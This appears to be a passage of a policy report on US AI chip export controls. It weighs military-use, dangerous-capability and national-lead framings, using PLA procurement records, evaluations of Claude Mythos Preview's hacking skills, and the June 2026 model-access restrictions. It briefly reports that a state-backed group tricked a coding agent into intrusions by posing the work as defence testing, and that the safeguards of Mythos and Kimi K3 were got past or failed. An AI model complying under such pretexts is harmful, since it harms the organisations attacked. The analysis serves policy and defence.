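The Stanford researchers could also interview engineers who were already running the applications and knew which computers they needed. Nobody has that experience with an AI ability that no model yet has, so any figure for the compute it requires is a forecast. It is also harder now to establish what an actor could use instead of the controlled hardware. In 1995 the alternative was a slower computer or a cluster of workstations. An actor refused AI chips today may be able to rent them abroad, or skip training by downloading an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone with suitable hardware can run.

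## Military use and weapons design

The narrowest threat that American officials cite is that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), or a laboratory or contractor working for it, will use restricted chips to design weapons, find targets, process intelligence, guide unmanned vehicles or plan operations. This description specifies an actor and a set of harms, but not how much compute each use requires.

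Most of the public evidence comes from the PLA, which advertises many of its smaller purchases so that companies can bid. The notices often name the chip or AI model a unit wants, but much less often show what it received.

### What the purchase records show

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to pick the requests out of a larger set, then read many of them. PLA units wanted help with a wide range of tasks, including detecting American ships and submarines, interfering with satellites, making deepfakes and advising commanders. But most budgets were small, deadlines were often three to six months, and no request was for a major weapons system.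 The researchers think many of the requests were for trial purchases, and they could not tell whether any of the products worked or entered service.

WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese firms, examined more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025 in *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Over 540 of the records name a particular chip model. The A100 appears in 177 records and the H100 in 58. The A800 and H800, which Nvidia made for China to comply with the 2022 limits, appear in 70 and 17 records respectively.

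The word "acquiring" in WireScreen's title is stronger than these counts justify. The Wire China, describing the same data, wrote that the PLA "sought" the chips. Failed tenders also leave records, and WireScreen found some, along with supplier shortages. Some of the A100 records may also date from before October 2022, when the controls first covered the chip. The timing is also unclear in a Reuters investigation carried by The Jerusalem Post. Reuters found that PLA affiliates were using and looking for Nvidia chips but could not determine whether they had stockpiled them before the restrictions.

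The largest contract in WireScreen's study is for a cluster of 474 nodes (linked servers), which the National University of Defense Technology ordered from a Chinese distributor for about $55 million. The university has been on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, since 2015. The cluster would hold nearly 3,800 AI chips if each node had eight, a common arrangement. But the price is about $116,000 a node, which is low for eight H100s, so the nodes may well have fewer or weaker chips.

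Other counts of chip purchases are very small. CSET's *Silicon Twist* found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips among 66,000 Chinese military purchase records from 2020. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Both figures are minimums because they include only chips mentioned in public documents.

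These studies can't be added up into a total, because one record may concern four chips or a whole cluster and classified purchases are missing. CSET's researchers concede that their documents do not reveal the scale of the PLA's use of American chips. Still, the studies show that PLA units kept asking for these chips, which counts against the claim by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them for security reasons. Many of the same tenders also require domestic technology, and Reuters found that PLA affiliates seek and use Huawei chips as well (Taipei Times, 2025).

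### How much compute each use needs

McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics. Such modelling can help a designer hide an aircraft from sensors or help a missile find one. Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary servers and have a combined TPP of about 253,000, roughly 2 percent of the amount that BIS's November 2026 rule treats as significant.

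The laboratory planned to use two language models, DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B, whose names give their size in billions of parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the larger model takes up 140 gigabytes, so it fits on two H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. The laboratory could use the other fourteen chips to run more copies or adapt the models to its own data.

Weapons designers also run simulations that need no language model. In July 2025 a unit requested a server with Nvidia H20s, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". A year earlier another asked for 10 million core-hours (one core-hour is one processor core working for an hour) on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide V100 or A100 chips. A machine with 10,000 cores, small for a supercomputer, would finish that much work in six weeks.

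For the other uses, the estimates in the table are based on the kind of model or calculation each requires. The examples come from the two CSET studies, but the scales are not the PLA's own figures.

| Use | What PLA units asked for | Likely scale |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons design | Electromagnetic and infrared modelling; system simulation | One or two servers in the known requests; detailed physical simulation can fill a supercomputer |
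| Targeting | Matching intelligence from several sources to a target's location; detecting ships and submarines | A few servers to run; more to train on large stores of sensor data |
| Intelligence | Translation, document search and image comparison with a DeepSeek model | A few servers at one site, rising with the volume of material |
| Autonomous systems | Control of more than 80 aircraft at once; DeepSeek-based command of unmanned vehicles | Small processors on board; servers for training and simulation |
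| Planning | Prediction of political events; advice on allocating forces | A few servers, or more to simulate many versions of a battle |

None of these requires a cluster as large as those used to train leading language models. A drone has to carry its own processor, so a data-centre chip can help only before the flight. Models that detect ships in images are also usually hundreds of times smaller than DeepSeek-70B.

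The marginal claim fits some uses better than the threshold claim. In January 2024, a unit of the PLA's Cyberspace Force specified that new servers with A100-class chips must run hashcat, a password-cracking program. Hashcat's guesses do not depend on each other, so twice as many chips can test twice as many passwords in the same time. Each chip denied therefore measurably reduces the number of passwords the unit can test, unless the unit replaces it with ordinary gaming cards, which also run hashcat well.

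The public record shows little about how much the controls have slowed weapons design. BIS named hypersonic missiles as a reason for the 2022 rule. Three years later, the Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) credited China with the world's leading hypersonic arsenal. Perhaps the arsenal would have grown faster with more A100s, but without an estimate of the difference, the missiles are poor evidence that the controls worked. The department rated China's military AI less highly. It judged that the features Chinese companies advertised in 2024 were either aspirations or "modest present-day AI capabilities for narrow applications", and that most of the unmanned systems still needed people to set fixed targets in advance or steer them remotely.

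### Civilian models in military hands

American officials have recently paid more attention to the models that Chinese companies build. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025) quotes the same Pentagon report describing language models as useful for coding in cyber operations, answering commanders' questions and tailoring propaganda. Officials wrote that the PLA gets access to these models through military-civil fusion.

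In June 2025, an unnamed State Department official alleged that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to Chinese military and intelligence operations, beyond publishing models that anyone can download (Reuters, reproduced in NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*). The official cited more than 150 references to the company in procurement records of the PLA and its suppliers. Reuters could not verify these references, and they are weak evidence that DeepSeek itself helped, because a contractor can install its open-weight models without asking the company.

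The PLA's desire for the models is much better established. McFaul and Bresnick reviewed requests for DeepSeek models in a cyber training range with "intelligent attack" functions, in a command system for groups of unmanned vehicles, and in propaganda work. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from procurement documents and found PLA experts who imagine using DeepSeek at every stage from reconnaissance to command. Reuters could not verify all of the tenders Cheung and Lau used.

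### Why the controls cover the whole country

If the danger is military use, BIS could refuse chips only to military users. The case for restricting the whole country instead depends on three premises: that sellers cannot tell civilian and military users apart, that nobody can track a chip after export, and that civilian models end up serving the military.

Taken literally, the claim about users is too strong, since WireScreen and CSET could study military buyers who put their names on public documents. But an American exporter seldom deals with those buyers. WireScreen counted 374 firms in the supply network, from listed companies to one-person shells, including some that switched from food trading to chip distribution in a day. Some military units asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands so that the purchase would look domestic. The Wire China found that at least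 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia lists as partners had won bids since 2022 to supply blacklisted buyers with military ties, though not every deal was shown to include Nvidia products. An investigator can often identify the military user a year later, but the seller usually has to decide whether to sell before that evidence exists.

If the definition of a military user is widened to include anyone with indirect ties to the defence industry, a user-by-user rule becomes in effect a country-wide one, but requires more paperwork. In a fact sheet on Chinese purchases, C4ADS (2026) lists networking equipment for medical AI at Peking University's Health Science Centre, and notes that the university has such indirect ties. It would be hard to find a large Chinese university without them.

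Dorsey (2026) wrote of AI chips that "we have no idea where they go" in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, published by the Heritage Foundation. That is a fairly accurate description of current practice, but chips can be tracked. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 CSET report by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, compares ways of locating them. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. Feldgoise and colleagues found this cheaper than physical inspection and recommended it, supplemented by a small number of inspections. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location checks (Transformer, *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*).

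IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes between checking where a chip is, who is using it and what they are using it for. A ban on a whole country can be enforced mostly by checking location, which is the easiest of the three to check, and this is perhaps the best practical argument for such a ban. Once BIS licenses H200s for civilian buyers in China, a timed reply from Shanghai cannot show a violation, because the chip is allowed to be there. A location check also misses rented computing time. WireScreen found that the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force had awarded a contract worth about $2.8 million for chip time at a commercial provider inside China. That is about half of what DeepSeek said it spent on computing to train its V3 model, though many experts consider DeepSeek's figure far too low.

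Site visits have the same weakness, as GAO found with supercomputers. BIS also had only 11 export control officers worldwide, according to Tom's Hardware's account of a Senate investigation, and CSET's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) points to continuing staff shortages. Officials can attach conditions on use to a licence, but GAO found in 2025 that BIS had removed some conditions, which BIS regarded as redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms. GAO recommended that BIS consult the other reviewing agencies before removing conditions.

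Of the three premises, the one about civilian models has the best evidence, and the tenders for DeepSeek and Qwen are hard to explain without it. It also describes the only one of the three problems that better enforcement could not fix. Even if every chip stayed with an honest civilian buyer, the PLA could still download the model that buyer trained.

### If an army needs only a few chips

Critics can argue that export controls won't stop weapons laboratories that need only a few chips. A laboratory that needs sixteen will get them from a shell company, a university or a stockpile, however strictly the United States limits large sales. Even if the controls blocked 99 percent of a million chips, the remaining 10,000 would be enough for more than 600 such laboratories.

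McFaul and Bresnick reply that the PLA depends on models from commercial laboratories, which do need chips in bulk. On this argument, slowing those companies down will leave the PLA with worse models. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, 128 times as many as the PLA laboratory wanted. The Pentagon estimates that DeepSeek and its parent company stockpiled about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation. It also judged that limited access to advanced chips still constrained China's AI sector in 2024.

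This is a good answer where the army needs the best model available, but it is weaker for the uses in the tenders. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model, for instance, is a version of Llama, the American company Meta's open-weight model, that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its own larger model. Qwen-32B is smaller still. With fewer chips, DeepSeek might have produced a worse 70B model, but the PLA laboratory could have used Llama instead. The army's loss is the gap between the model it gets and the best one it could otherwise have downloaded. That gap may be small for translation or document search. It could be large for finding unknown flaws in software, but there the danger comes from the abilities of a general model, regardless of who runs it.

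The reply also changes the threat from a military laboratory designing a weapon to the Chinese AI industry and the general quality of its models. The amount of compute that matters then grows from sixteen chips, or even 3,800, to whatever the industry can use. Defining the threat this way is close to saying that the United States should stay ahead.

### How the Netherlands and Japan word the purpose

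The United States also persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict machines for making advanced chips, and each gave its own reasons. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, set out three aims in a letter to parliament on 8 March 2023 that did not mention China. The government wanted to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses, such as military deployment and weapons of mass destruction, to avoid unwanted long-term strategic dependence, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership.

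Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, announced controls on 23 types of equipment on 31 March 2023. He cited preventing military use and Japan's responsibility, as a technological nation, for international peace and stability, and said Japan had no particular country in mind.

Nishimura's wording is closer to the narrow military threat than anything BIS has issued since 2022, but it does not identify who poses that threat. The Dutch letter combines military use with leadership, much as the American rules do. In practice, Japan and the Netherlands both require licences for exports to China, and officials decide on each application. Leaving China out of the wording avoids a diplomatic quarrel, but it also means that nobody outside the ministry can test the controls against their stated purpose.

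### A cloud company with one military customer

Suppose a Chinese cloud company has 20,000 restricted chips and thousands of customers, including a PLA institute that rents 100 chips to process satellite images. The company is plainly commercial, and 99.5 percent of its computing is unrelated to the military.

A user-by-user rule would let the company buy chips as long as it refused to serve the institute. BIS's January 2026 terms for the H200 work roughly this way, since they require the recipient to screen its remote customers. Such a rule is weak because it relies on a Chinese company to deny its own country's army access on behalf of the United States, and BIS could do little to check whether it did.

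A country-wide ban avoids relying on the company, but it denies the company 20,000 chips to stop the use of 100. It may not stop even that use, because a company short of chips would probably turn away a game studio before the army. The shortage would hurt the institute mainly if it made the available models worse, and the institute may not need a very good model for satellite images.

Alibaba is the nearest real case, and the facts are in dispute. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo claiming that the company had given the PLA technical support against targets in the United States. Bloomberg's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025) notes that the memo did not specify the targets. The Financial Times could not verify the claims, and Alibaba called them "completely false", according to TRT World.

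The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies on 8 June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that it had posted a version with both names in February and withdrawn it within minutes without explanation. Alibaba sued. *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (Tang, 2026) reports the Pentagon's claims that Alibaba is affiliated with the state commission that manages government assets and that it contributes to the defence industry through an affiliation with the industry ministry. Alibaba denied any relationship with the commission and said of the ministry that "a regulator is not an affiliate".

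A judge ruled for Alibaba in October, but only on a related ban that had caused the company to lose its Washington lobbyists (ChinaTechNews, *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban*, 2026). The listing limits Pentagon contracts and does not itself forbid chip sales.

The Pentagon's published grounds are the wrong kind of evidence for a decision about chips. An official would want to know which PLA unit uses Alibaba's cloud, for what work, and on how many restricted chips. The May 2025 request for Qwen-32B does not answer these questions either, because Alibaba lets anyone download that model. The laboratory could run it without becoming an Alibaba customer, and would still have it if Alibaba were refused more chips.

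## Dangerous abilities of AI models

Officials can also define the threat as a dangerous ability of a model, such as finding and exploiting software flaws at scale or helping someone make a biological weapon. Under this definition, a chip control works if it keeps a rival from getting a model with that ability, or delays the rival long enough for others to prepare.

A definition based on dangerous abilities, unlike one based on military use, does not depend on who owns the computer. It covers a criminal gang with a good hacking model but not a PLA laboratory that translates documents on sixteen H100s. It also does not depend on whether the United States has a general lead over China. China could trail the United States in every kind of AI and still have a model that can break into a power company's network.

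Some dangerous abilities need more hardware than others. Hacking is largely a search through many programs for a few useful mistakes, so it benefits from many copies of a model working at once. Someone who wants advice on growing a pathogen may need only a few long conversations, which one server can handle. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes tests in which the company's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave better advice than earlier models on key steps towards a biological weapon, but still made critical errors that limited how much it could help. A government weapons programme already employs biologists, so the greater worry is probably a small group that has none. Refusing chips to China would affect such a group only through the models that Chinese companies publish.

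The best public evidence on a dangerous ability concerns hacking, and much of it comes from a single model.

### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not make it generally available because of its hacking ability. To exploit a flaw in a program, an attacker must find the flaw, called a *vulnerability*, and write an *exploit*, which uses it to crash the program or take control of it.

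Claude Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in turning software vulnerabilities into working exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers tested the model on vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times, whereas an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

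To look for new vulnerabilities, the researchers started many copies of the model, each with a short instruction to find a security flaw in a different file of the same program. A final copy checked the reports. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines over the internet. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

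Carlini and colleagues had not trained the model specifically to hack. They attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. A rival that only wants a better programming assistant may therefore also get a model that is better at hacking, and it is hard to control one ability without controlling the other.

Anthropic restricted access to the model to give defenders a head start. When Anthropic announced the model, developers had yet to fix more than 99 percent of the vulnerabilities it had found. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave the model to eleven partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that they were most worried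 by the model's ability to combine small exploits into a complete attack.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises that no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It took over the whole network in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-protected target.

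In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. Most of those tests measure how well a model exploits vulnerabilities, and Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding them. Serious recorded flaws at 21 organisations rose to 262 percent above their 2025 level in May, but Glasswing had also paid for extensive searching, and earlier models might have found the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos.

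A threat definition based on Mythos should name the ability to write exploits and chain them together, because models that rivals already had in April may have been nearly as good as Mythos at spotting flaws.

### Huang's argument: China already has enough

About a week after the announcement, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Nvidia's chief executive for his podcast episode *Jensen Huang* and asked whether a Chinese model comparable to Mythos, trained and run on American chips, would threaten the United States. Patel said he was undecided about chip sales and was arguing against his guest's position.

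Huang answered with a version of the threshold claim, which has three premises:

1. Anthropic trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of ordinary computing capacity.
2. China has that much. Its chips are comparable to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200 and on which developers trained most current models. China also has abundant electricity, so its companies can make up for slower chips by connecting more of them.
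3. Once a country has enough compute to train the dangerous model, refusing it further chips does not remove the danger.

Huang concluded that the United States should instead reduce the risk through talks, with American and Chinese researchers agreeing on what not to use AI for.

He gave no figure for the compute that went into Mythos, so listeners could not check the first premise or compare that compute with China's. He was inconsistent on the second premise: he called China's compute "enormous", but later said that the United States had a hundred times more than anywhere else. Both could be true, since one percent of a very large amount may still be enough to train one model, but little would be left for anything else. There is a separate dispute over how many chips Huawei can make.

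The third premise holds only for whether a rival can ever train such a model. It doesn't cover when the rival would finish training or how many copies it could then run.

In *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) found the whole argument incoherent. He asked why developers would pay so much for Nvidia's chips if they could do as well by wiring together cheap older ones. Huang had also praised Chinese researchers for inventing clever algorithms because they were "limited in compute". Smith's objection shows that more and better chips are valuable to an AI company, but it does not show that China lacks the compute to train one model like Mythos. A company may have enough chips to train a dangerous model and still want more to train it faster or to serve customers.

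### Patel's argument: every chip adds something

Patel accepted that China could eventually train a model like Mythos. He relied on the marginal claim and supported it with five premises:

1. Because export controls deny China the best chipmaking machines, it can produce only about a tenth as much compute as the United States has.
2. More compute lets a developer reach a given ability sooner, so American companies get there first.
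3. Being first gives defenders time to repair software, as Anthropic's partners were doing.
4. Compute also limits how many copies a rival can run, and a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand.
5. China has electricity to spare, so chips from Nvidia would add to its own supply and not merely replace it.

Huang objected that the same logic would forbid the sale of ordinary processors, memory and even electricity. Patel answered that the United States does restrict machines for making advanced memory. Huang has a point, though, because an official cannot work out where to stop from the marginal claim alone. He also thought the benefits of selling were large, mainly because he wants the world's AI developers to keep building on American technology.

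Huang and Patel disagreed less than the tone of their interview suggested. Huang said that the United States should "always be first" and have more compute. When Patel asked about China getting the next Mythos first, on Nvidia hardware, Huang said that would not be good. They still disagreed about how much a shipment of chips would change when China got such a model and how many copies it could run, and about whether China would simply use Huawei's chips if it could not buy Nvidia's.

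Patel's premise about repair time needs the most scrutiny, because a delay helps only if people use it to repair flaws. Anthropic had professional reviewers check each serious report before sending it to a program's maintainers, which limited how fast reports went out. It committed to publishing the details within 135 days of each report. Maintainers might need most of that time to write a repair, and their users then have to install it. A rival delayed by three months would find many of the flaws unrepaired, so a delay of a year would be far more useful.

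### What evidence would settle it

To test Huang's position, an analyst would need to know how much compute Anthropic used to train Mythos and how much a Chinese company could devote to one training run on its largest available cluster. If the Chinese company could already use more compute than Anthropic did, a shortage of compute alone does not prevent a Chinese equivalent of Mythos. A Chinese model that matched Mythos would also support his position if it was trained only on Chinese chips, but not if it was trained on smuggled or rented Nvidia chips, because it might have taken longer to develop without them.

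To test Patel's claim about copies, researchers would instead need to measure how the number of distinct, usable exploits grows as an attacker goes from a thousand runs to ten thousand. If most of the later runs rediscover the same flaws, extra chips add little. The closest published result is about using more compute within a single attack. AISI let models generate up to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) in each attempt on the simulated network. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, and AISI expected more compute to improve its results further. This supports Patel's claim, but it does not show that ten times as many copies would do ten times as much damage.

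Records of when maintainers repaired the flaws, and when users installed the repairs, would show whether the delay was worth having.

### Illustration: a rival with one tenth of the compute

Suppose a leading country has 100,000 AI chips and its rival has 10,000 of the same kind. The 10-to-1 ratio comes from Patel, and the figure of a thousand runs to search one program comes from Anthropic's OpenBSD test. The other numbers are invented.

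If the leader used all its chips for 90 days to train the model, the run took 9 million chip-days. The rival would need 900 days, or about two and a half years, to repeat it. If the leader used only a fifth of its chips, the rival could repeat the run in 180 days using all its own chips. If the leader used a tenth, the rival would also take 90 days, although it would have to stop its other AI work during that time.

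Now suppose each copy of the finished model needs eight chips and one search run takes a day. The leader can run 12,500 copies and the rival 1,250.

| Task | Leader, 100,000 chips | Rival, 10,000 chips | Rival after buying 10,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run of 9 million chip-days | 90 days | 900 days | 450 days |
| Training run of 1.8 million chip-days | 90 days, on a fifth of its chips | 180 days | 90 days |
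| Copies running at once | 12,500 | 1,250 | 2,500 |
| Searching one program | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
| Searching 1,000 programs | 80 days | 800 days | 400 days |

The effect on training depends heavily on how much of the leader's compute went into the model, and the interview does not give that figure. The rival can always run only a tenth as many copies, but this matters only for large jobs. It hardly slows a rival that wants to break into one system, but a rival that wants to attack a whole economy before defenders react would be seriously short of copies.

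The rival may also get less out of each chip. In its 2025 comment, Anthropic quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that Chinese laboratories could need up to four times as much compute to match American results. If the rival needed four times as much, the 900-day run would take almost ten years. Anthropic was arguing for tighter controls, and Liang's estimate is now old.

### Ways around a shortage of chips

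Training a model of a given ability takes less compute as developers find better designs, data and methods. If the compute needed in the illustration halved every year, a rival that waited a year before starting would need 450 days instead of 900, and would finish 85 days sooner than if it had started at once. Huang considers such improvements more important than hardware and thinks China's main advantage is its many researchers.

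Prices suggest how much cheaper it has become to use a model with a given ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, cost $12.50 per task. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later and matched by AISI to Opus 4.5 on short tasks, cost $0.28. The compute needed did not necessarily fall by the same factor of 45, because prices include profit margins and discounts. Prices also don't directly measure the cost of training.

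The leader can use the same improvements to train something better. Falling requirements therefore undermine a policy of keeping one fixed ability from a rival more than they undermine a policy of staying ahead. But the fixed ability becomes less dangerous as defenders repair the flaws it can find.

A rival does not need to train its own model if someone publishes a capable open-weight one. AISI notes that the developer then cannot monitor users, stop them from removing safeguards, or withdraw the model. The rival still needs chips to run it. The download page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters take up 2,800 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of about twenty H200s. A small group could rent that many chips, but a national hacking campaign would need many times more. Denying chips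 to a rival that can download the model therefore limits only how many copies the rival can run, so Patel's fourth premise holds even where his second fails.

In *distillation*, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model's developer has already used the compute needed to solve difficult problems, and the imitator can learn from the solutions. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links the weak hacking results of another Moonshot model to a White House accusation that the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable. That explanation is plausible, because an imitator can collect few exploits from a model whose safeguards block requests for them. If it is right, distillation spreads general skill faster than the hacking ability that Anthropic had restricted.

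An attacker may not need its own model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a hacking campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers tricked Anthropic's coding agent by presenting the work as a test of defences, then used it against about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. No limit on chip exports to China would have stopped the hackers, because they were customers of an American service.

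### How Chinese models perform on hacking tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, also tests Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the open-weight model, released in June, was as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI found a similar gap on short tasks and a larger one on simulated networks. Overall, AISI judged that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

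Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on the same simulated network that AISI had used for Mythos Preview, with the same limit of 100 million tokens.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed, of 32 | Full takeovers in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 (restricted) | 22 | 3 |
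| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable American models tested by July | – | 28.5 | 6 or 7 |

Three months after the Mythos announcement, the best Chinese open-weight model performed slightly better than Opus 4.6 and clearly worse than Mythos. The gap was wider in exploit writing. On 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the most capable American models did so on an average of 20. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these exploits.

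Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and made the weights public on 4 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The previous version, K3, had scored 33 percent, so the removal took away only about a sixth of the improvement.

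*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, for which Moonshot used substantially more compute. Huang can point to a Chinese company that had enough compute to raise its model's hacking score from 33 to 81 percent in about three months, while Patel can point out that the company used more compute to do it. Running K3.1 Pro on the tests in the table would show how close it is to Mythos, and knowing which chips Moonshot used would show whether export controls affected the timing.

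Moonshot's decision also shows that a developer can partly separate a model's hacking ability from its other skills, although Carlini and colleagues found that they improve together. The company made that decision itself, and American chip rules neither required nor rewarded it.

### The June 2026 restrictions on model access

In June the US government tried controlling the ability itself. On the 12th, three days after Anthropic released a stronger version called Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent the company an "is-informed" letter, which lets the department impose a licence requirement on one company without issuing a general rule. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including those living in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that someone had found a way past the models' safeguards and could get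 working exploits from them.

Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government offices in allied countries lost access without warning. A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. On 1 July the company restored international access to Fable, its more widely used model, with tighter safeguards.

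Legal commentators called this the first use of export controls against access to a running model. It also departed from the government's usual view that letting a foreigner use American software remotely is not an export, which had allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 had also covered models, but it controlled their weights, and it determined which models to cover by the compute used in training. A fixed compute threshold catches fewer dangerous models as training becomes more efficient.

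The letter identified the source of the danger much more precisely than any chip rule. It named two families of models, and government testers had already seen at least one of them take over a simulated network. By contrast, the November 2026 limit on remote access is equivalent to about 760 H200s, which could hold nearly forty complete copies of K3.1 Pro's parameters. The limit is the same if the chips are used to make cartoons.

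The letter was far less exact about people. It treated a French hospital, a Chinese intelligence officer and an engineer on Anthropic's staff alike, while the chip rules at least single out companies from particular countries. The government also published no criteria, so another developer could not have worked out whether its next model would need a licence, whereas a chip designer can calculate a product's total processing performance before building it.

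Officials could make such a control more predictable by publishing a test and a score, such as complete exploits for a certain number of Chrome vulnerabilities. Since October 2026, Anthropic has itself sorted security professionals into three levels of access to its strongest hacking models, depending on their work. A published score would need frequent revision, though, because tests quickly become too easy for new models. Epoch AI found that several of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with its competitors were already too easy to distinguish them.

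An advantage of chip controls is that a shortage of chips may delay abilities that nobody has yet foreseen, whereas a government can restrict access to a model only after somebody has built it and noticed what it can do. The letter also depended on Anthropic running the models on computers it controlled. The US government can't restrict Kimi K3.1 Pro in the same way, because anyone with enough memory can download and run it.

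## Keeping a national lead in AI

A government that cannot predict which abilities AI models will gain next can try to stay ahead in all of them. The Biden and Trump administrations have both cited American leadership as a reason for the chip controls. An official with this aim has to say what the United States should lead in and by how much, but does not have to name a particular weapon or hacking test.

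### Four kinds of lead

"Lead" can mean several things in this debate:

- a lead in *chip quality*, when one country's companies make better chips than the other's;
- a lead in *total compute*, when one country's companies have more computing power altogether, however good each chip is;
- a lead in *model capability*, when one country's best models do better on the same tasks, which researchers often express as the months the other country needs to catch up;
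- a lead in *use*, when one country's companies and armed forces put models to work more widely.

A country can be far ahead in AI chips and barely ahead in AI models. Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, but its chips are slower than Nvidia's and it makes fewer of them. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, calculate that it will produce roughly 25 times less total compute than Nvidia. Chinese models nevertheless trail American ones by only months. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that companies across the American economy already widely use Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and almost as good as the best.

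A chip shortage may limit how widely a country uses AI before it limits the quality of the country's best model. A laboratory can set chips aside for one training run, but a company serving millions of customers needs them all the time. Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, said in May 2025 that tighter American controls would widen the gap between China and the United States in adopting AI, at least in the short term. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, quoted Wang in his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen, 2025).

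### From a fixed distance to the largest possible lead

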